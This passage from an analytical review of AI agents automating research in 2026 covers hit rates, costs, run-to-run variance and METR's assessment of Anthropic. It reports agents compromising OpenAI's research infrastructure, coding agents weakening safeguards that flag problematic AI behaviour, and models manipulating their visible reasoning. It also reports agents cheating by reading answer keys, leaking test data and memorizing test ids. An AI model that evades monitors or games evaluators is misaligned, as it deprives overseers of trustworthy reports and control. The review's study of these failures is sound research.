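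The hit rates may not be comparable, since the engineers had discarded their weaker ideas before anyone counted them. Most of AgentX's ideas were never tested, and about 10% of the tested ones succeeded. If the engineers' 5.1% hit rate mainly covers ideas they tested, AgentX did better per experiment. The difference in value per launch does not depend on how either side counts ideas, so it is stronger evidence that the engineers chose better ideas. But an engineer who succeeds 0.08 times a week launches something about once every 12 weeks, so the engineers' averages are reliable only if they cover many people or a long period.

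The 3.7 figure also treats a copy of the software as equivalent to a person and leaves out computing and the time people spent reviewing, which may limit how far a company can expand such a system.

### Why ideas failed review

According to the AgentX team, platform and data constraints caused 91.4% of the 268 rejections, and the agent's own mistakes caused 8.7%. The most common reason, at 64.7%, was a conflict over a parameter that another experiment was already using. Another 14.5% of the rejected ideas needed data that the system did not have. Weak hypotheses and risks to protected metrics together accounted for only 1.2%.

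That last figure underestimates how many ideas were weak. Each rejected idea went into one category, in a fixed order that began with parameter conflicts and put weak hypotheses near the end, so a bad idea that also needed a busy parameter counted as a platform problem. The 91.4% also includes repeats of earlier experiments, which the agent's records should have prevented.

The AgentX team also classifies coding failures generously. It attributes over 95% of them to infrastructure, but 70% were wiring errors, violations of compiler rules and badly structured branches in code that the agent had written. Templates might prevent many of these failures, as the team suggests, but the failures are still coding errors.

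The parameter conflicts also weaken the team's forecast that output will grow almost in proportion to the number of workers. The forecast assumes that ideas do not compete for a shared resource, yet competition for parameters caused nearly two thirds of the rejections. The team suggests checking which parameters are free before the agent starts proposing ideas. This would prevent wasted proposals but would not create room for more experiments.

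During the trial, the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, and weekly launches rose from two to five. Over the same period, the system was learning the platform's rules, partly by rewriting its agents' instructions and keeping a rewrite only if it did better on replayed tasks. Growth may therefore slow once the agents make few avoidable mistakes.

### The gains in live use

The eight launches in the main feed increased the time people spent in the app by a total of 0.561%. The two in local services brought in more than 100 million yuan in annualized revenue.

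If all 95 main-feed experiments had tested changes with no effect, two or three would still have passed a test at the usual 5% significance level. Eight changes launched, clearly more than that, so most of them probably helped. But the selection effect applies here too, because the system launched the changes that measured best. The average main-feed gain was 0.07%, not far above the 0.02 to 0.03% gain from the first version of the sharing formula, which the agent considered unreliable. The 0.561% also seems to be a sum of separate results. Karpathy tested his agent's changes together on a larger model. The equivalent here would be an A/B test of all eight launches together against the old version.

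A separate AgentX study shows how poorly offline scores can predict live results. The agents reproduced 113 papers on recommendation models and combined parts of the best ones into 214 new designs. Of the 180 that finished training, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model on public datasets. The company selected 22 of these to test on users. Five improved the live metrics, and two passed the launch review, increasing the time people spent watching live streams by 0.865%.

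### OpenAI's figures on agent use

A research programme is harder to A/B test than a video feed. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. The total includes subagents, and many agents run at the same time.

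OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures only how long the agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as "research output". An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time.

The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference (computing for running models) a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The 90th percentile was more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By October the two figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that part of such an increase can come from switching to more expensive models. The figures are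 also totals per person, not the cost of an experiment, which controlled studies measure better.

OpenAI's researchers also wrote code faster and ran more experiments. Experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown a lot. More experiments do not guarantee better models. A new idea has to work, someone has to build a way to test it at scale, and it has to fit into the main training run, so a delay at any step can hold up the rest. By Amdahl's law, the work that people still do limits overall speed more as agents take over the coding. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

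The evidence of saved labour is more direct in technical support. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that people had moved their questions to another channel with human helpers.

OpenAI concludes that it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

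### Success and intervention rates

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent classify work sessions by whether the researcher's request had been fulfilled. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain. Excluding uncertain cases can change the result considerably. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere between 40% and 70%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rate does not apply to research tasks in general.

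By this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. An intervention could be a small clarification or a rescue, and the figure leaves out tasks that failed despite an intervention. It is also hard to compare with the intervention counts from Safdar and Saadeldin and from Prime Intellect, because each of those counts comes from one long supervised project, while OpenAI measured the share of many shorter tasks in which someone intervened.

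OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, uses an updated method. EconoTimes reports the follow-up's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

| Tasks, by the time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers include only unaided successes, so they are not directly comparable with the September ones. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help in 25% of complex inference coding tasks. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in, so the estimate does not support the description in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) of agents failing 75% of these tasks.

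For monitoring training runs, the rate between August and mid-October was 79%. Differences between monitoring and work on inference and serving code probably explain the gap. An agent that monitors a run looks for signs such as a crashed job or a sudden jump in the loss, and many runs have no problem to find. Inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, has to be fast as well as correct and work with a large body of existing software, so an agent can go wrong in many more ways. Some mistakes, like the four bugs in Li's collision-detection campaign, also produce no error message.

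Even 79% is a modest rate for a monitor that works alone. A missed fault can waste days of training, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

The large gap also makes the overall trend harder to interpret, because the average depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the average would be 52%. With 70% monitoring, it would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the doubling from 23% to 46% could overstate or understate the agents' improvement, depending on whether the work became easier or harder.

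OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This shows how much the staff value the agents, but the choice was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If their recollections are right, agents had begun to contribute to the choice of ideas as well as to the engineering.

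### The July incident and the pause

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down its training container service, which runs programs in isolated environments. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Other work continued or resumed earlier under tighter controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

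On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions on the model. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory's overall research, because researchers find other uses for the computers. The comparison covers only one week, and work on the other models may have been less valuable.

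The problems continued despite the new controls. In an incident report of 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems, according to EconoTimes. An agent that can edit monitoring code poses the same problem as one that can edit its evaluator, but the people relying on the monitor may also miss other failures.

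Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also warned in September that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check its intentions. According to Kahn, Pachocki explained that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and can sometimes complete multi-step tasks without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic relied on such reasoning to catch cheating in its August study. Pachocki expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress.

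### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's figures describe how people use agents, whereas METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models improve as a result. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The data covered both released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

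The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Comparison | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
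| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It suggests that the result across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

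A faster rise in scores does not show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading, the rate rose to 1.9 times the old rate, and AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have made research about 1.6 times faster (1.9 / 1.2), which is less than the headline figure suggests.

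METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and there was no comparison group. A controlled test would need two similar research teams, one with current agents and one without. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did much worse on open questions. The result may therefore overstate the gain on less well-defined abilities. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

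Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust the one METR chose.

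The assessment also showed that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

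METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers without access to the private version would have had little reason to suspect this.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take and relies partly on Claude's ratings, so Claude helps measure its own contribution. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a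 broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

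## Cost and variation between agents and repeated runs

An experiment loop takes model fees, GPU time and people's attention. The table compares these for the main cases of 2026. The last row comes from *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* by Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026), who had a Claude agent implement and tune 26 methods for turning X-ray measurements into images. Every row is missing at least one figure, marked with a dash.

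| Case | Experiments | GPU-hours | Model fees | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's two-day run | about 700 | — | — | — |
| NanoGPT speedrun, spring | about 10,000 | 14,000 | — | about 100 interventions |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's image network | about 100 | 2,400 | — | 7 interventions |
| Li's collision detection | 10,469 | 3,227 | about $2,000 | — |
| Quran app, 12 runs | 183 | — | — | — |
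| Anthropic, April | — | included in fees | $18,000 with computing | — |
| Anthropic, August, one team | about 150 | about 75 | up to $960 | — |
| Epoch AI, one agent | — | up to 3,000 | — | — |
| Unpublished papers, one run | hundreds | — | $1,000 to $3,000 | over 100 hours reading logs, all runs |
| AgentX, three weeks | 100 | — | — | — |
| CT reconstruction | about 1,100 | 134 | — | hours for the methods, more for the scanner geometry |

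The August figures are estimates that assume five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour, and 150 methods that each take half an hour on one GPU.

The data on human time are the weakest. Interventions vary too much in length to convert a count of them into hours, and OpenAI's figures for spending per researcher don't supply the missing data either.

Cost per experiment is easy to calculate but says little about value. Li's search cost about 19 cents in model fees per experiment, but 8,730 of those experiments had scores from a contaminated test set. A more useful figure is

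cost per confirmed gain = (search + confirmation runs + people's time) / gains that hold up on fresh data

Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments at $2 each and keeps ten changes. Repeating each of the ten on eight seeds costs $160, and a person paid $100 an hour spends four hours checking the results. The total is $760, so if three changes hold up, each has cost about $253. The small convergence exponent in Li's search suggests that later gains tend to cost more.

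People's time can easily be the largest cost. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than 100 hours reading logs. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, 100 hours would cost $15,000, about three times the model fees for the three runs. A routine review would be quicker than a study of how agents fail, but reviewers would still have to find the same kinds of mistake.

### Seven agents, five runs each

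One run of an agent can be much better or worse than the next. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) measured this on seven machine-learning tasks, including language modelling, image classification and time-series forecasting. Seven agents ran five times on each task, for 245 runs in total. The agents could change the training code but not the evaluator, and had one GPU for 40 to 120 minutes.

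The overall score is the average improvement over a simple baseline, so 0.30 means 30% better. The table also gives the mean and standard deviation for two of the tasks. Segmentation means labelling every pixel of a photograph.

| Agent | Overall, mean | Overall, best of five | Image classification | Segmentation | Valid runs out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.302 | 0.325 | 0.690 ± 0.018 | 0.807 ± 0.034 | 34 |
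| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.320 | 0.681 ± 0.025 | 0.832 ± 0.007 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.287 | 0.325 | 0.664 ± 0.052 | 0.786 ± 0.023 | 35 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.281 | 0.315 | 0.662 ± 0.059 | 0.805 ± 0.022 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.593 ± 0.064 | 0.730 ± 0.043 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.190 | 0.257 | 0.602 ± 0.055 | 0.604 ± 0.177 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.188 | 0.273 | 0.561 ± 0.099 | 0.626 ± 0.174 | 33 |

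The segmentation baseline was 0.660. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen scored below it on average, but their best runs reached 0.740 and 0.780. Someone who saw only the best runs would conclude that both agents improve the model.

Reporting only an agent's best run favours inconsistent agents. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Two agents that both average 0.65, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10, would then have expected best scores of 0.67 and 0.77. In Kampa and colleagues' results, counting only the best runs raises Qwen's overall score by 45% and Opus 4.7's by 8%, and moves GPT-5.5 from third place to a tie for first.

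Six runs produced no valid score, and the means exclude them. Sonnet 4.6 failed in two of its five language-modelling runs because it saved the model in a form the evaluator could not load. Its mean for that task covers only the other three runs, so it overstates what a user could expect from a single attempt.

The order of the leading agents is also uncertain. About three quarters of Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 comes from image classification, where they differ by only about one standard error.

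Agents that ran more experiments did not get better results. Qwen launched the most training scripts, up to 36 in one run, and came last, while Opus 4.7 launched the fewest and came first. Many of Qwen's scripts tried different settings for the same type of network, whereas Opus 4.7 tried several types and then refined one. The comparison covers only seven agents of different ability, so it does not show that running fewer experiments is better, but it is another reason not to judge a loop by its cost per experiment.

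### How many runs a comparison needs

Five runs are too few to rank agents of similar ability. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program on a million flights the agents never saw, using the probability that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one.

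For the median combination, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the averages of the six combinations. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

The usual formula for the number of runs each agent needs is

*n* ≈ 16 (*σ*/Δ)²

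where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs of each agent, and half a standard deviation takes 64. For the differences between agents in their study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the number at roughly 39 to 113.

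Getting a better program takes far fewer runs than ranking the agents does. The best of three attempts, chosen on separate evaluation data, typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. But someone has to reject rule-breaking programs before choosing, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Most of the ten trained on data meant for evaluation or calculated features from the flights being scored. The gains were also partly specific to the year of the data, and on flights from the following year the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

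Repeating whole runs may not be the best use of computing time. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) compares three ways of using the same amount of compute on 13 research tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single run averaged 0.47, the best of four runs averaged 0.54, and a method that splits the search into branches averaged 0.78. The branching method's scores also varied less from run to run.

### Rare successes with an older model

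*ResearchGym* (February 2026) shows that an agent's best run can be misleading when most of its runs fail. Its main agent used GPT-5, which is now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents succeed.

The agent worked on the problems from five 2025 conference papers without seeing the papers' methods. Each run could use up to $10 in model fees and 12 hours on one GPU. With GPT-5, the agent beat the supplied baselines in one of 15 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 32%.

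On average, the agent reached 39% of the human method's score, and the best of its three runs reached 76%. The gap was largest in continual learning, which means training a model on a series of tasks without losing what it learned earlier. The agent's average accuracy there was 31% and its best was 80%. That best run reached about nine tenths of the human method's 88%, but it was still below the supplied baseline's 87%.

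The one success was also mixed. The task was to identify which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. The agent beat the baseline by 31% on one measure and fell 8% short on the other, and the reported gain of 11.5% is the average of the two.

The main part of each task cost $4.31 per run in model fees, so the fifteen runs that produced one improvement cost about $65, excluding GPU time. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best run of each task another $10 and 12 hours did not improve the results.

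### Why the best agent depends on task and price

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compared four agents at writing programs that control fluids, for example by adjusting small jets to smooth a falling film of liquid. All four had the same instructions and simulation budget on seven problems.

| Agent | Average score | Model fees per problem | Fees per unit of score |
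|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.13 | $11.90 | $10.53 |
| Fable 5 | 0.98 | about $8.95 | $9.13 |
| Claude (Opus 4.7) | 0.88 | $12.79 | $14.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | — | — |

Fable's fee per problem follows from the other two figures in its row. Fable was the cheapest per unit of score, and Codex scored highest. Codex costs about $3 more per problem than Fable and scores 0.15 higher, which works out to $20 per additional unit of score. The extra expense is worthwhile for a controller that will run for years, but not for a quick trial. Comparing fees per unit can also favour a bad agent. One that scored 0.50 for $2 would cost only $4 per unit but might be useless in practice.

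Garnier and colleagues report averages without margins of error, so the gap between Codex and Fable may be partly due to chance. They also describe Claude as about 50% better than Gemini and Codex as about 50% better than Claude, but by their averages the differences are 76% and 28%, respectively.

The agents rank differently on other tasks. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight GPUs for 12 hours per run. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the models by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. Codex came last here, although it was the best agent at flow control. The two studies used different model versions, which may explain part of the reversal.

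Even within one study, the ranking depends on how the results are combined. Sonnet had the best result on nine of the 20 benchmarks and Opus on six. Opus had the higher average gain, 10.4%, because of two large gains, 64% on a power-grid problem and 46% on images of Mars, which account for more than half of that average. Zhong and colleagues do not treat the averages as a leaderboard because long runs vary too much. The order of Claude and Codex in the Quran study also depended on which parts of the score counted.

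### The same model in another scaffold

In Garnier and colleagues' test, each language model ran in its own company's command-line tool, so the scaffold changed along with the model. They attribute the differences to the models alone, but the scaffolds may also have contributed.

*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) separated the effect of the model from that of the coding agent by running three models in both Claude Code and Codex. The 240 runs covered business tasks, such as dividing a company's revenue among nine software applications, rather than machine-learning research. Each figure in the table is an average of 40 runs.

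| Model | Cost in Claude Code | Cost in Codex | Tokens read from cache, Claude Code | Tokens read from cache, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.68 | $0.75 | 0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.8 | $1.54 | $9.11 | 93% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.91 | $8.49 | 91% | 0% |

Opus cost about six times as much in Codex as in Claude Code, and Sonnet about nine times as much. The more expensive Codex runs did not produce better work. With the more detailed of two sets of instructions, Opus passed 96.5% of the checks on one task in Claude Code and 95.5% in Codex. On the other task, it passed 98% in both.

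Caching probably explains most of the difference. At every step, the scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model again. If each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens, the model reads

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. Providers often charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they have stored from the previous step. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, the model reads 5.05 million tokens. Without a cache, all of them cost the full price. With one, only the 100,000 new tokens do, and the other 4.95 million cost a tenth as much. The bill for input is then 8.5 times lower.

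Caching doesn't fully explain the cost difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol read nothing from the cache in Claude Code and still cost slightly less there than in Codex. The costs are the scaffolds' estimates, not billed amounts. Errors that the agent never recovered from occurred in 38 Codex runs, compared with five in Claude Code, and retries may have added to the cost.

Claude Code can also be the more expensive scaffold. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same open model cost $0.08 per run in the pi scaffold and $1.86 in Claude Code, again mainly because of caching. A team therefore has to measure the cost of the exact combination of model, scaffold and provider it plans to use.

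The instructions in a scaffold can affect the results as much as the choice of agent. Zhong and colleagues added scheduled checklists, and instructions for generating research ideas and managing experiments. Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The gain for Opus was larger than the original gap between the best and worst agents.

### Spending after the tests pass

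Some of the money is spent on work that changes nothing. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied about 6,000 runs in which open models fixed software bugs. It replayed the runs and used hidden tests to check the code at intermediate points.

After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 66% in the SWE-agent scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, 80 to 87% of these runs ended with the same code they had when the tests first passed.

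Some of the extra work was useful, since the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Stopping at the first pass saved 24 to 31% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent, but lowered the share of bugs fixed by up to 3.9 percentage points. Stopping only after the same code had passed twice saved 23% and lowered the share by 1.0 point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand that a loss of up to 2 points was acceptable, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger one.

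They break the effect of a stopping rule into three parts:

change in success rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the code later, and *δ* is the net share of such changes that would have fixed the bug. A negative *δ* means later changes break more than they repair. This was true for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stopping early improved its results. The two scaffolds had similar *δ*, but the model later changed its code in 40% of stopped runs in SWE-agent, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. The cautious rule therefore lowered the results by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent.

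Asking the agent to stop worked badly. When Yang and colleagues asked it at the first pass whether to submit, it agreed only 6 to 7% of the time, although the code was already correct in most of the other cases. Telling it to submit once the relevant tests had passed saved 8.4%. Fine-tuning the model to follow the cautious rule saved 30% but lost 1.2 points.

Small cost savings are hard to distinguish from chance. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that cost varies by 2.4 to 8.4% between runs with identical settings, so a method that appears to save 5% in one trial may save nothing. Yang and colleagues avoided most of this variation by applying their stopping rules to recorded runs, where the only difference was when the run ended.

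These stopping rules do not carry over directly to machine-learning research. A training score can always improve, so there is no clear end point like a bug fix passing its tests, and a rule would have to stop the agent after a set number of experiments without progress. That could end a run too soon, because it is normal for scores to stay flat for a long time and then jump. Some research agents already stop too early on their own. In Kampa and colleagues' tests, Codex used only half of its time on average, and Kirgis and colleagues' first two agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

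### Where the human hours went in CT reconstruction

In Maier and colleagues' project, the agent wrote all the code and people gave instructions. It ran about 1,100 iterations in 134 GPU-hours, or roughly seven GPU-minutes each. The agent needed little supervision for the 26 methods and added 13 of them in two days.

Most of the human effort went into the software that converts the scanner's spiral measurements into flat slices. The agent needed many rounds of correction before this part was physically right. The effort was well placed, because every score on the real patient scans depended on it (the simulated breast scans did not need the conversion):

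score = max(0, 1 − error of the method / error of the standard reconstruction)

Suppose a method has an error of 0.05 and the standard reconstruction has an error of 0.10, which gives a score of 0.50. If a fault in the conversion doubled the standard reconstruction's error to 0.20, and the method compensated for the fault and kept its own error at 0.05, its score would rise to 0.75 even though the method was no better.

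Maier and colleagues estimate that people spent only hours on the methods and the benchmark, based on 7.5 minutes for every saved change to the code. The total is probably too low, because someone can spend an afternoon examining images or checking results without changing any code.

The agent spent 20 iterations looking for a very small method for breast scans and got stuck at a score of about 0.50. A person then began suggesting directions it had not tried, and it reached 0.62 in another 20 iterations. No comparison run was done without suggestions, so the agent might have found some of this improvement alone. The agent also kept missing obvious faults in the images, which left the score as the only reliable guide.

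That score depended heavily on the data. The breast scans were simulated and contained no noise. When Maier and colleagues added a little noise to the test scans, the score of the best method fell from 0.89 to zero, while another method rose from 0.72 to 0.93. Retraining on noisy scans returned the original best method to first place, with 0.96. The validation scans were as clean as the original test scans, so further iterations on them would not have revealed the weakness.

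## What reviewers must check, and how much AI reviewers can take over

An agent finishes a research run with a score, some code and usually a write-up, and any of the three can mislead. Six checks would catch most of the faults in the cases so far. Their order matters because a failure at one step can make the later ones pointless. For example, reviewers don't need to repeat a run on fresh seeds if the program contains the test answers.

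| Check | Case that shows the need | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the metric capture the goal? | An agent measured formality by counting words from a list | Compare the score with a second measure | Choose both measures |
| Did the agent see the answers or change the evaluator? | Codex wrote memorized verse ids into its programs | Lock files, log access, search the code | Decide what counts as cheating |
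| Does the code do what the write-up describes? | Li's code ignored two of the settings in the agents' designs | Run the code and compare its output with the paper | Decide whether the results support the conclusion |
| Does the gain survive fresh seeds? | A *MedForge-RSI* configuration fell from 87.0 to an average of 79.3 | All of the reruns and statistics | Decide how small a gain is worth confirming |
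| Is it new? | GPT-6 Astra based a method on SDPO without disclosing it | Search for earlier work | Judge whether the difference matters |
| Does it transfer? | An alignment method brought no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Run the test | Choose a setting close to the intended use |

### Numbers that measure the wrong thing

A program can calculate a score correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives an example from the broadest test so far of agents that review one another's research. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server and refereed them. The human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics, and had to leave the coding and editing to the agents. At one point, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement, when the errors showed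 only that a service was receiving too many requests.

Software can compare a score with a second measure that the agents do not optimize. Chen and colleagues did this with Petri and found that their best method against deception had changed behaviour much less than its benchmark score implied. But people had to choose Petri, and a second measure that missed the same problems would not have revealed the gap. Making such choices takes relatively little human time because a project needs them mainly at the start, before the agents have spent their budget. AgentX likewise has a person approve each idea before an agent writes any code.

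### Exposed answers

Software can do most of the work of hiding answers from an agent and detecting when it has seen them. A hash shows whether anyone has changed the evaluator, a separate user account stops the agent from reading held-out data, and a script can search programs and logs for leaked answers.

AI reviewers can also find leaks if they read the code. In the 936-agent study, a journal's AI referees stopped working when their credit ran out, so the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting papers. According to Maier, it found a fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper and withdrew it because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment.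 With the leak removed, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

Even when reviewers detect cheating, they may not be able to recover the true score. METR had this problem when it measured the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
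|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | — |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would give a better estimate, as long as the model didn't find new loopholes.

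Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR might be more concerned if later models showed much less cheating, since those models could have learned to hide it. A search that finds no cheating is therefore weaker evidence that a model didn't cheat if the model is good at avoiding detection.

### The write-up and the code

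Epoch AI's staff had to read transcripts to discover what two misleading write-ups had left out. A larger test shows how much an AI reviewer misses when it reads only the paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote 117 computer-science papers using a simple scaffold called ResearchArena. Each agent chose its own ideas and wrote three papers in each of 13 fields. A paper cost about $9, compared with about $1,040 for FARS, a more elaborate automated system.

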